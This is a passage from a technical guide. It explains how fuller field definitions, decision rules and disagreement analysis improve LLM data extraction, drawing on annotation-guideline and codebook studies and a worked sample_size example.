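Suppose researchers planned to recruit 130 patients and randomised 120, half to each of two painkillers. They named two primary outcomes, pain and sleep. They analysed 112 patients for pain (57 in one group and 55 in the other) and 109 for sleep, and 104 patients completed the trial. A review team that pools pain scores wants 112. It could specify the field in three ways:

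1. **Name only:** sample_size
2. **With a definition:** "Number of participants the researchers analysed."
3. **With a decision rule and a tie-break:** "Number of participants the researchers analysed for the primary outcome, all groups combined. If there are several primary outcomes, use pain."

The table shows which readings each version leaves open.

| Reading | Answer | Name only | Definition | Rule and tie-break |
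|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 130 | Open | Removed | Removed |
| Randomised | 120 | Open | Removed | Removed |
| Completed the trial | 104 | Open | Removed | Removed |
| Analysed for pain, one group | 57 or 55 | Open | Open | Removed |
| Analysed for sleep, all groups | 109 | Open | Open | Removed |
| Analysed for pain, all groups | 112 | Open | Open | Open |

The definition removes the planned, randomised and completed counts. The decision rule removes the single-group counts, but the tie-break is needed to choose between pain and sleep because both are primary outcomes here.

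Even the third version of the description could fail on another report. Some researchers analyse the same outcome twice, once for all randomised patients, with estimates replacing missing scores, and once for only the patients with recorded scores. Both numbers then fit the description, and the team needs another rule to choose between them.

A simple formula shows how much a fuller description can raise accuracy. Let u be the share of documents on which the open readings give different answers. Let b be the share of those documents on which the model gives the intended answer before the change, and a the share after it. If nothing changes on the other documents, then

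gain = u × (a − b)

In a review of 50 trials with 20 open cases, the share of open cases, u, is 0.4. If the model returns the analysed number in 30% of those cases when given the bare name and in 95% when given a definition, the definition raises accuracy across all 50 trials by 26 percentage points. If the bare name already produces the analysed number in 90% of the open cases, the same definition adds only 2 points. Accuracy falls if the model interprets the longer text less reliably than the bare name.

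A description can raise a published score only if the annotators followed the convention it describes.

### Adding definitions to bare names

Kim and colleagues added the human annotators' guidelines to a prompt that had given only category names. They found some of the largest gains, but not on every dataset. GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.73 on NCBI Disease, while the three models gained only 0.05 to 0.08 on BC5CDR.

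The difference probably comes from how clear the category names are. Most readers would apply BC5CDR's two categories much as the annotators did, but NCBI Disease has less obvious ones such as "Modifier", which covers disease names that describe another noun, like "ALPS" (an immune disorder) in "ALPS phenotype". A model that labels "ALPS" there as a specific disease is correct about the medicine but assigns the wrong category. Modifiers make up 218 of the 791 mentions in the test abstracts.

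Under the NCBI guidelines, annotators also mark the shortest phrase that names the disease, and skip general words such as "syndrome" but keep "cancer" and "tumor". Medical knowledge alone wouldn't be enough to infer these rules. With the guidelines, GPT-5's precision rose from 0.45 to 0.78 and its recall from 0.48 to 0.68.

Kim and colleagues also compared reasoning models with versions that reasoned little or not at all. When both had the guidelines, reasoning improved F1 in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.26. The average gain was 0.09 with the guidelines and 0.06 without them, so reasoning may be slightly more useful when a model has detailed rules to apply. The guidelines also helped at low reasoning effort, where they raised GPT-5's F1 on NCBI Disease from 0.40 to 0.69.

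The team then tried to improve the guidelines automatically. A model annotated ten development documents, and the software picked out the model's most common type of error. The model explained the error, drafted a general rule and inserted it into the guidelines. The process repeated until a new rule no longer helped.

This usually added another 0.01 to 0.03 F1, but it added 0.05 for GPT-5 on BioRED, the third dataset. The gains were statistically significant for Gemini on all three datasets and for GPT-5 on BioRED, but not for DeepSeek on any of them.

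One new rule shows why the gains were small. GPT-5 had missed conditions that appeared in lists, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". Given a rule to mark them, it did, but it also marked "copper accumulation", which the annotators had left unmarked in a description of another disease.

After refinement, GPT-5 reached only 0.76 on NCBI Disease, while Kim and colleagues cite agreement of about 87.5% between the human annotators. The two figures may not be exactly the same measure, but the guidelines seem to have helped people more than they helped the model.

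*LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from fuller descriptions on industrial documents. The study used 80 French reports of power-grid incidents and an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. The ontology had 16 types of entity, such as substations, and 21 types of relation, such as "occurred in". One prompt listed only the type names. The fuller prompt also included a description of each type and the types of entity each relation can connect.

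Adding the descriptions raised Gemma3 27B's F1 score from 0.42 to 0.57 on finding entities and from 0.51 to 0.70 on classifying relations. The other two models tested also improved. Without descriptions, GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.44 on entities and 0.48 on relations, and Mistral-Small3.2 24B scored 0.49 and 0.53.

Substations are often named after places, so "Toulouse" in the reports could mean the city or the substation there. Belfadel and colleagues observed that descriptions reduced confusion between the two. The relation scores may overstate what definitions alone can do, since a list of permitted connections directly rules out some wrong answers. The researchers chose these three models because they had done best of eight with the thin prompt, so weaker models might have gained less.

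Definitions can help with more familiar categories too. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) had models classify scientific citations as background, method or result. Adding a definition and one example sentence for each label, with everything else unchanged, raised F1 from 0.663 to 0.758 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 0.629 to 0.657 for Phi-4-reasoning. When they also gave gpt-oss-20b the papers' abstracts and author lists, which don't explain the categories, its F1 fell from 0.758 to 0.732.

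A few years ago it was unclear whether models could use written definitions. *GoLLIE* (2023) presented a model trained to follow annotation guidelines. On extraction tasks it hadn't seen in training, it did better than earlier systems that didn't use guidelines.

Fonseca and Cohen (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, tested general-purpose models on sentences from chemistry papers and company reports. They labelled the company reports themselves, because the models might have seen the chemistry labels in training. The models consistently did better with short definitions than with a bare list of categories. But when the researchers swapped definitions among the categories, only models with at least 70 billion parameters followed the new definitions, and only to a limited extent.

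### Adding rules to definitions

Kosuri and colleagues used their four collections of medical studies to test what further instructions add when fields already have descriptions. In EviStreams, the user writes a description of each field, and the software drafts hints and rules that the user can edit. The researchers removed the hints, rules and examples but kept the descriptions, the models and the rest of the pipeline. They compared scores on 17 forms (groups of related fields, such as those about patients) with three models, for a total of 51 comparisons.

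The full specification scored higher in 40 of the 51 comparisons. The mean gain was 0.049 macro-F1, but the median was only 0.014. More than half of the total gain comes from one form, index_test, which records the diagnostic test that each oral cancer study evaluated. Without the hints, rules and examples, Claude's score on this form fell from 0.724 to 0.247, and Gemini and GPT had similar drops. Excluding these three comparisons reduces the mean gain to 0.023.

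The average gain also varied between collections. It was about 0.05 on the gum-disease trials, about 0.02 on the antibiotic trials, and almost zero on the ibuprofen trials, where losses offset the gains.

Kosuri and colleagues describe the drop for index_test as a collapse in recall, meaning the models failed to return many values in the reference. Hints about where to look could have prevented that as easily as rules about which value to choose. The researchers removed everything at once, so the test can't separate the two effects or prove that decision rules can make up for an unclear field.

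They conclude that the specification matters far more than the choice of model. That is clearly true for index_test, but the evidence is weaker for a typical form, because the median gain of 0.014 is smaller than the gap between the best and worst model on three of the four collections.

Kosuri and colleagues had also tuned the full specifications on pilot papers from the collections they later scored, an advantage that a new project might lack. The test therefore measures the benefit of additions already fitted to those reviews. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test specifications written for a new review without a pilot.

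They also didn't test field names without descriptions. The descriptions came from detailed review protocols, so even the thin version was probably much better than "Number of participants in the study". The experiment therefore shows what the other parts add to a reasonable description, but not what the description itself contributes.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the three versions of sample_size. The models read a news report and classified what one political actor had done to another. The 15 categories have conventions that few people would guess. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out counts as a protest, and ending it counts as yielding.

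The researchers kept the texts and categories fixed and changed only the guidance, or codebook:

| Guidance | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|
| Category names | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |

One of the added rules was that peacekeepers sent to help count as aid, not as military mobilisation. Short definitions produced about two-thirds of the gain, and the examples and rules produced the rest. When the researchers merged the categories into cooperation and conflict, the full guidance raised F1 only from 0.893 to 0.914. Most of the difficult distinctions disappear at that level, since a threat and a protest are both conflict.

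Answers can be unstable even when average scores improve. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed, although accuracy stayed almost the same (0.619 before and 0.625 after). The models they tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger models may be more stable.

Two further studies suggest that more detailed descriptions improve accuracy. *AAS-RAIL* (2026) describes a system that extracts the properties of industrial equipment. A Qwen model got 62.6% of the properties right when given only example values, and 73.8% when given written guidance for each property.

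In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), a model extracting social factors that affect health did best with the complete human guidelines. A model-written summary of those guidelines gave the lowest recall. It explained the general structure of the task but omitted many details about individual fields.

### Small gains and losses

Mishra and colleagues compared prompts that gave only category names with prompts that added codebook entries, using their three collections of political texts. They added the full codebook for protests and political violence, but generally only the 30 of 49 entries most similar to the text for manifestos. The table shows F1 with and without the entries.

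| Texts | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 0.449 → 0.548 | 0.591 → 0.704 |
| Manifestos | 0.394 → 0.404 | 0.443 → 0.485 |
| Protests | 0.665 → 0.658 | 0.664 → 0.652 |

The protest result is easy to explain, because the categories have everyday names such as "rally" and "march". The manifesto result is more puzzling, because many of the 49 categories are specialised and a codebook might be expected to help a lot. The selection of entries doesn't seem to be the cause, because Mistral did not score significantly better with all 49. The sentences, which have a median length of 17 words, may often contain too little information to apply the definitions.

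Labelled examples can also make a codebook redundant. When Mishra and colleagues put 8 to 20 similar texts with their correct labels in the prompt, adding the codebook changed F1 by between −0.046 and +0.001. However, the models seem to have relied heavily on the labels of those similar texts. On the manifestos and the reports of political violence, taking the most common label among them gave most of the same benefit. A team with thousands of old records could use them as examples, as long as it still wants to follow the convention they were labelled under.

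In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on datasets of toxic comments. Giving the models each dataset's official definition of what to label raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the kinds of help the researchers tried, including definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning, the models corrected just 34.8% of their initial errors. Errors made with high confidence were especially hard to correct.

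A fixed idea of toxicity may have kept the models from applying the definitions. Casanova and colleagues also suggest that the human labels may not match the official definitions. In their test, a definition of hate speech from a dataset of Fox News comments scored 82.6% on average, slightly better than the official definitions. In extraction, too, a description that matches the annotators' habits could score better than one that states what the team wants.

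Weaker models sometimes do worse with more guidance. In a pilot by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's F1 score fell from 0.101 to 0.067 when it received the annotation guidelines. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) compared a basic and a fuller template for extracting data from handwritten forms. The fuller template raised the best models' accuracy by about 1% to 3%, but GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did substantially better with the basic one. A specification that works on a leading model therefore needs retesting before a team switches to a cheaper model.

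Stronger models can also follow individual rules less reliably as a prompt contains more rules. A tie-break for sample_size is worth including if trials in the collection often have two primary outcomes, but it only lengthens the prompt if none do.

### When a fuller description is worth writing

If a field is unclear, a better description should help people as well as models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this by having three people and 13 models classify the same texts twice, first with standard instructions and then with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also moved closer to the people's answers, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64, but two older small models got worse.

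Even careful people couldn't apply the original instructions consistently, so the instructions were a large part of the problem. However, agreement alone doesn't show that the new rules match what the original researchers wanted.

The exact wording of a rule seems to matter less than which rule a team chooses. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, gave three recent models competing definitions of concepts such as protest and terrorism. Some definitions of protest, for example, include labour strikes and others don't. Depending on the concept and model, changing the definition changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, while rewording a definition without changing its rules changed 1.4% to 22.2%. For every concept and model, changing the definition had a larger effect than rewording it.

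The 61.0% is a misleading measure of how carefully a model applies definitions. It comes from Claude Sonnet 5's labels for fake news, where some definitions depend on facts about the news outlet but the texts were single-sentence claims. Under most of the definitions and paraphrases, the model gave nearly every claim the same label, so a new definition could change most of the labels at once. Mamaev and colleagues also had no reference answers, so their results show that current models respond to definitions but not that definitions improve the answers.

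A fuller description is likely to help a lot with sample_size if many trials lost patients and the model often picks a count other than the one the team wants. It will probably help little with country, because most teams mean the same thing by it and many trials take place in only one country. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) suggests that models rely more on definitions in specialised domains, where they have less knowledge from training. That would make descriptions most useful for a team's own codes and categories.

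These comparisons don't show how much a fuller description will improve a particular field. Most of them involve sorting texts into categories. Kosuri and colleagues ran the test closest to an ordinary extraction pipeline, and found a median gain of only 0.014 from adding to existing descriptions. A rule that resolves a real ambiguity is still worth writing, because the few fields that need one can improve far more than that.

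When a report leaves out a number, a field's description can tell the model to return null, but it can't supply the number. If a team adds a clear rule and the score doesn't change, the team should check whether its annotators followed the same rule before rewriting the description again.

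## Finding unclear fields through disagreement and rewriting them

A clear rule can help some fields a lot and others not at all, so a team needs to know which of its fields are unclear. It can find them by filling in the same field for the same documents more than once and looking for answers that differ. If one person reads the report of the 120-patient trial and records 120 for sample_size while another records 112, the field's definition probably allows both.

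### What each comparison can show

The two answers can come from two people, two runs of one model, two different models, or a model and the reference annotations.

| Comparison | What disagreement may mean | What agreement can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | The field or the document is ambiguous, or someone slipped | Both learned a convention that the instructions omit |
| Two runs of one model | The model has no strong default reading | The model picks the same unwanted reading every time |
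| Two different models | Their defaults differ, or one is weaker | Both have a default that the team doesn't share |
| Model and reference | Any of the above, or an error in the reference | The model and the annotators made the same mistake |

The best way to test the wording is to have two people apply it separately, with nothing else to go on. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) cites a set of instructions for sorting politicians' statements about European summits by who gets the credit. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa). Independent coders who had only the published instructions reached about 0.43. Much of what the original coders agreed on probably came from the training and was never written into the instructions. A language model, like the independent coders,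 has only the written instructions to work from.

Repeated runs of one model are cheap but much less informative. Suppose that whenever a report leaves the choice open, a model returns the number randomised with probability q and the number analysed otherwise. Two runs then agree with probability

agreement between runs = q² + (1 − q)²

With q = 0.95, the runs agree on 90.5% of the open reports, but if the team wants the number analysed, only 5% of the answers for open reports are right. Low agreement between runs is still a useful warning.

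Some teams also set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at each step, so repeated runs should agree even if the instructions are unclear. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, tested a prompt for detecting self-harm at temperature zero on 100 synthetic psychiatric notes, and every run produced five false alarms. They also suggest checking whether small differences in a note's phrasing affect the answer, which is a better test for unclear criteria.

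Models from different companies are more likely to have different defaults. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. The 13 models disagreed most on the texts that three human coders also disagreed on.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, turned this kind of disagreement into a score. Six models from six companies labelled what tutors said in online maths lessons, using 29 kinds of tutoring move plus "none". For each remark, the researchers calculated

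D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all differ. The score does seem to find difficult cases. With the first version of the instructions, the F1 score was 0.660 for the ten labels with the least disagreement and 0.295 for the ten with the most.

D can be misleading for a field like sample_size, though. If six models split evenly between 120 and 112, D is 0.39. If four return 112, one returns 120 and one returns 104, D is 0.48, even though the even split is the clearer sign of two competing readings. The votes are therefore worth checking as well as the score.

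All six models may also default to the same reading of an unclear field. If they all return the number randomised, D is 0 and the field looks clear, even if the team wants the number analysed. The team can find such fields only by comparing the models' answers with its own.

### Drink-driving verdicts in Slovakia

Knap and colleagues made all four comparisons on the same fields. Two law students separately annotated each of 200 descriptions of drink-driving from Slovak criminal judgments, and another person, who saw no model output, resolved their disagreements to produce the reference. After seeing the first results, the team revised the definitions, categories and extraction rules, and students annotated the descriptions again. GPT-5.6 Terra then extracted the values with each version of the schema.

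Across the seven fields with fixed categories, the share of values that matched the reference rose from 51.8% to 69.6%. Agreement between the students rose on all seven.

| Field | Human agreement (kappa) | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SubstanceUsed | 0.38 → 0.64 | 0.399 → 0.923 |
| LicenseStatus | −0.03 → 0.57 | 0.282 → 0.655 |
| TypeOfRoad | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.385 → 0.762 |
| RefusedTesting | 0.04 → 0.29 | 0.507 → 0.667 |
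| MeasuringMethod | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.557 → 0.639 |
| VehicleType | 0.39 → 0.60 | 0.909 → 0.945 |
| ReasonForCheck | 0.01 → 0.47 | 0.217 → 0.156 |

The model also got better at finding the right passage. The share of extracted passages that overlapped sufficiently with the reference passage rose from 55.2% to 63.9%, a measure that also includes fields without categories.

Clearer instructions may not account for all of the improvement. Each version of the schema had its own reference annotations, and the first set may have been poor. Under the first version, two students gave the same licence status for only 18% of descriptions, so the reference must have depended heavily on the person who settled their differences. The model's score of 28.2% on that field could partly reflect errors in the reference. Knap and colleagues acknowledge that the students had also gained practice by the second round.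 They also tested the new schema on the same 200 descriptions whose results had guided the revision.

ReasonForCheck, which records why the police stopped the driver, is the exception. The students agreed on it far more often in the second round, yet the model's accuracy fell. This may be because the students had come to share an understanding that the written instructions didn't convey. The kappa between the model and the reference was 0.12, compared with 0.47 between the students.

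LicenseStatus shows why consistent output from one model is weak evidence that a field is clear. Under the revised schema, two runs of GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.90, the second-highest of the seven fields, but the kappa with the reference was 0.51. A team that had checked only repeated runs would have considered the field one of its clearest. Comparing models would have exposed the problem, since GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini agreed with GPT-5.6 Terra at only 0.41 and 0.45. The likely difficulty is still verdicts that don't mention the licence.

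But disagreement between models doesn't always point to an unclear field. On SubstanceUsed, GPT-5 mini agreed with GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.40, about as poorly as on LicenseStatus. This time GPT-5.6 Terra matched the reference well (0.84) and GPT-5 mostly agreed with it (0.78), so the smaller model, GPT-5 mini, was probably making mistakes.

The team then applied what it had learned to 200 descriptions of people who drove despite a ban. It stated in advance whether each field could hold several values, and had annotators answer questions in fixed categories or formats instead of selecting passages. Agreement was higher for most fields, and seven of the 11 reached a kappa of at least 0.68 between human annotators. Knap and colleagues count nine, because two more fields reached that level in every comparison except the one between humans. The team tested only one version of this schema, and several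 fields were dates or durations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stricter design helped.

The failures in this second collection had different causes. In 18 of the 21 disagreements about additional traffic violations, one person had recorded a violation that the other missed, which looks like an attention problem. For the type of vehicle, people agreed at only 0.35, while two runs of the model agreed perfectly and matched the reference at 0.88. The annotators had handled partly anonymised sentences differently, even when the vehicle was still visible. The category was clear enough, but nobody had written a rule for redacted text.

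Knap and colleagues also used a model to propose fields, which can create unclear ones. If two proposed fields overlap, a value could belong in either. A single round produced 44 fields. Four rounds over 40 descriptions produced 83, but 17 of those never received a value in later descriptions. In a similar run, telling the model to avoid overlaps cut the number of proposed fields by 18%. The researchers also tried automatically merging fields with similar descriptions, but found no similarity threshold that removed the duplicates without also merging different concepts.

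### From a disagreement to a new rule

Once a team has found a field with many disagreements, it has to decide whether the wording is at fault. Tai and Li describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled development documents and calculate precision and recall for each category.
2. Find the categories that the model confuses.
3. Read five to ten documents for each kind of confusion and decide what caused it.
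4. Rewrite the entries whose wording caused the errors, one at a time.
5. Compare the old and new versions on documents that played no part in the first four steps.

The third step requires the most judgment. If the instructions clearly support the reference, the model made an error. If they support the model, or if similar documents have different reference labels, the problem is in the reference. If the instructions are incomplete or contradictory but the intended concept settles the case, better wording can fix them. If the concept doesn't settle it, someone has to make a new decision about what to measure. Tai and Li rewrite an entry only when the same fault in the wording explains the disagreement in most of the documents they read.

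Tai and Li tried this on reports of political violence in Pakistan, with 12 categories and Llama 3.3 70B. The model did worst on "Other", and put 30% of the reports that belonged there under "Assassination". The instructions for "Assassination" included any case where someone found a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture, so an unexplained killing qualified. Tai and Li then required the report to indicate that the killer singled out the victim. They also replaced the vague entry for "Other" with two specific conditions. On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535.

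They did not redefine another weak category, government attacks on civilians. The model found only 46% of these attacks, but the reference labels were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were sometimes labeled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on armed groups. A new definition might have raised the score by matching one of these two labelings.

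For a numeric field like sample_size, a team can group the mismatches by the interpretation of the field that would produce the model's value. If the model and the reference differ on 20 trials, and in 15 of them the model gave the number of participants randomised, the field definition probably lacks a rule about which number to extract. If the 20 wrong values match no particular interpretation, the model is probably misreading tables.

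In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models’ (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly rewrote a prompt for extracting the type of model used in each of ten COVID-19 simulation papers. Their first version was "What is the simulation modeling approach used in this paper?" In the fourth, they asked for the general type rather than the model's name. In the fifth, they told ChatGPT not to infer a type that the paper doesn't state, and in the sixth, they told it to ignore supplementary methods. These additions specified the level of detail, whether to infer, and which of several methods to count. With the seventh version, which mostly broke the task into steps, all ten answers were correct.

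Across six fields, the number of values ChatGPT got right rose from 26 to 43 out of 60. It still did worst on the fields where the researchers had disagreed most. Before discussing their answers, two researchers had differed on 6 of 30 values about the basic set-up of the studies and on 11 of 30 about how the simulations represented human behaviour. ChatGPT ended with 28 of the 30 set-up values right and 15 of the 30 behaviour values. On compliance with public health measures, it never got more than three of the ten papers right. This was GPT-4 in early 2024, so a current model would probably do better, but the researchers would still have disagreed.

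Reviewing extraction errors can reveal a rule that specialists take for granted. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (2025) refined its extraction rules for breast cancer records on 10 cases and then on 20. One refinement concerned HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. A laboratory score of 2+ is borderline, so the rule required a second test, of the gene itself, before deciding the patient's HER2 status.

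### Who supplies the missing decision

A model can draft the new wording, but it lacks information about which reading the team wants. He et al. tested how much that information matters. Two education experts had written a first version of the tutoring instructions and then spent six months improving it. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol revise the first version using remarks on which the six models disagreed, and they varied what the experts contributed. They measured accuracy on 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled.

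| How the instructions were revised | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version, no revision | 53.4% | – |
| Model alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts check the model's edits | 52.0–53.7% | 53 minutes |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 55.2–60.5% | 179 minutes |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain why | 64.9% | 169 minutes |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | About 300 hours |

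Results did not improve when the model rewrote the instructions alone, even though it had every disputed remark and the reasons each model gave. This information showed that a boundary was unclear, but not which side a remark belonged on. Checking the model's edits hardly helped either. Results improved when the experts supplied decisions, either as general answers or as labels with reasons.

The comparison with the experts' own version is biased in favour of the quick methods. The experts gave their three hours of input after six months on the project, so they were drawing on answers they had already worked out. The 300 hours also included labelling thousands of remarks. The experts had written their version partly for themselves, so its form may not be the best one for a model. With only one project and two experts, the exact ranking could easily change with other projects or experts.

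Automatic rewriting can do better when it has correct answers to learn from. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o annotated the NCBI Disease abstracts and updated the guidelines after analysing its errors on five of the abstracts. The group's later study used a similar method. In another version of the 2025 experiment, a human expert updated the guidelines.

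| Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.36 |
| Original guidelines | 0.46 |
| Guidelines rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| Guidelines rewritten by a human expert | 0.58 |

Nearly half of the total gain of 0.22 came from giving the model the original guidelines. Automatic rewriting added 0.04, and the human editor added 0.12. In the group's follow-up with stronger models, automatic refinement usually added even less.

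The human's edits raised F1 on modifiers from 0.22 with the original guidelines to 0.51, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.07 on phrases that name several diseases at once. A rewrite can improve one field while damaging another, and an overall score can hide the damage.

Some of the remaining errors came from decisions that weren't in the guidelines. The annotators had based what counted as a disease on MeSH and OMIM, two medical reference vocabularies. MeSH lists "tumor" as a disease term, so the annotators marked it, but GPT-4o often skipped it. A rewriting loop can add such terms to the guidelines one at a time as the model misses them. Giving the model access to the vocabulary would be more direct, and Kim and colleagues plan to try it.

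*PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) rewrites whole schemas automatically. It starts from a schema and a few examples with correct answers, generates artificial test documents, runs an extraction and rewrites the schema to fix the errors. It may split a field such as price into a currency and a number. It also writes a short program that converts the results back to the original format, so that other software doesn't have to change.

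Some of these rewrites choose between possible meanings of a field. In one example, the software replaced "price" with a field for the new price in a product update, excluding the old price. The examples with correct answers have to show which meaning the user wants. If none of them includes both an old and a new price, the software can only guess.

The largest improvement Shrimal and colleagues report, 64.7 percentage points, came from a separate checking step rather than from rewriting the schema. This step detects missing fields, values that don't appear in the source, and broken format rules, then prompts the model to try again. With the original schema and these checks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 24.5% to 89.2% on a collection of web pages. Rewriting the schema without the checks took it to 31.4%. Across five models and three collections, rewriting alone added between 0.8 and 7.8 points.

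### Testing the new wording on other documents

A rewritten field often looks better on the documents that prompted the rewrite. Suppose a team reads ten trial reports and notices that the abstract always gives the number analysed. The team adds "use the number in the abstract" to the description of sample_size, and all ten values are then correct. But in the next hundred reports, many abstracts give only the number randomised. The rule worked on the first ten reports because of a coincidence, which retesting on those reports could not reveal.

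Mahmoudi and colleagues measured their improvement on the same ten papers they used to write the prompts, and they acknowledge the risk of doing so. Kim and colleagues don't say whether the abstracts they scored included those that guided the rewriting. Shrimal and colleagues saw performance rise for the first five or six rounds and then dip, which they attribute to overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the examples).

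In Tai and Li's results, the gain in F1 for "Other" shrank from 0.17 on the development reports to 0.11 on the new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the second gain, 0.03 to 0.19, excludes zero, but it is wide enough to show that a test on ten documents could have established little.

Saha and Edgcomb recommend changing the prompt one edit at a time on a development set, going back to the previous version if results get worse, and stopping when further edits no longer help. They then recommend freezing the prompt and running it unchanged on other documents. For each of their two tasks, they used 100 notes for development and 200 for the final test. A different model wrote the final notes, so that the prompt couldn't benefit from one model's style. All the notes were synthetic, so the routine is more useful than the scores.

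A new wording also needs testing on the model that will use it. Tai and Li based one revision for the summit statements on the errors of another model, Gemma 4 31B. On new statements in the targeted category, it raised Gemma's F1 by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. It also lowered Llama's F1 by 0.054 in a neighbouring category. Other revisions helped both models.

Even a gain on new documents shows only that the model now matches the reference more closely, and the reference may follow a convention the team doesn't want. Tai and Li suggest having people who haven't seen the project apply both versions of the instructions, which would show whether the new wording is clearer.

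### When no wording settles the value

Some values remain unclear even after a good rewrite of the field. A new report may contain a case that nobody foresaw, or the team may not have decided what it wants. The pipeline can then flag the value for a person to review, leave it empty, return several candidates or ask the user.

To flag values, the pipeline needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) has GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once with a prompt that asks for a value for each named field and once with a prompt that asks it to scan the page and list the values it finds. The model tends to invent values for missing fields with the first prompt and to overlook inconspicuous values with the second, so a disagreement between the two readings suggests an error. A small classifier combines their agreement with the model's token probabilities,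 image sharpness, and data from OCR (software that turns an image of text into characters).

The table gives the ROC AUC of several signals, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Signal | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's own confidence rating | 0.692 |
| Token probabilities | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs of one prompt | 0.744 |
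| Agreement between the two prompts | 0.828 |
| OCR data | 0.896 |
| All signals except those from the second prompt | 0.911 |
| All signals | 0.928 |

In the top confidence band, 99.1% of the values were correct, compared with 73.3% overall. Kumar's statement that this band covers 80% of the values can't be right, because at least 79% of all values would then be correct. The test set contained only 267 values, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The classifier also worked fairly well on receipts without retraining, with an ROC AUC of 0.858.

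The two prompts beat five runs of the same prompt, at a lower cost. But most of the improvement came from the OCR data, which suggests that many of the errors came from text that was hard to read. An underspecified field is a different problem, because if a legible report prints both 120 and 112, either number would probably get a high score. The second prompt could still help if it lists both, but a team would have to test this on its own unclear fields.

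Leaving the field empty is safer than guessing if a wrong value would cause harm. Shrimal and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants to change a price from $29.99 to "either 39.99 or 49.99". A simple extraction returned 49.99, while the version with the checking step returned nothing. The published checks don't fully explain the empty result, since 49.99 does appear in the message. An empty value can also mean either that the document contains no answer or that it contains more than one, and a reviewer would need to handle the two cases differently.

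The earlier idea of storing each candidate with its meaning would keep that information. In JSON, the record could look like this:

```json
{
  "sample_size": null,
  "sample_size_candidates": [
    {"value": 120, "meaning": "randomised"},
    {"value": 112, "meaning": "analysed"},
    {"value": 104, "meaning": "completed the trial"}
  ]
}
```

Sometimes several answers remain even after careful discussion. In a study by He and colleagues, experts settled on more than one label for 6.1% of the tutors' remarks. The researchers had to score each model against the first label on record, so a model lost credit if it chose another label the experts had accepted.

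A team may not need to choose between readings of a field if the choice doesn't affect its conclusion. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes using disagreement between models to calculate a range for the final result, instead of assuming each text has one right label. In the earlier example of two trials with 200 randomised and 182 analysed patients in total, the team could report a total between 182 and 200, and leave the field unsettled if both ends lead to the same decision. The range is reliable only if the candidate readings include every defensible one, and models with the same default may leave one out.

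Asking the user is the only option that can supply a missing convention. In He and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol used the disputed remarks to write six questions about each label, covering what it requires, what it excludes, how it differs from its closest neighbour and how to handle borderline cases. For sample_size, a question might be, "Should the field include patients who left before the analysis?"

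The experts rated the questions 7, the maximum, both for mental effort and for raising distinctions they hadn't considered. Their answers helped most when GPT-5.6 Sol could also revise the other labels mentioned in those answers. But accuracy was higher when the experts labelled remarks and explained their choices. They had answered the questions without seeing the remarks behind them, and research on criteria drift suggests that people often discover what they want only when they look at a case. A question about sample_size will probably get a better answer if it comes with two or three reports where the numbers differ.

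## Splitting an instruction into smaller questions

A developer can split a broad question about a document into several narrower ones and combine the model's answers. Researchers call this decomposition, and *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi et al., 2022) presents it as a general method for complex tasks. In data extraction, the term covers at least four techniques, which differ in how much they help with an underspecified field.

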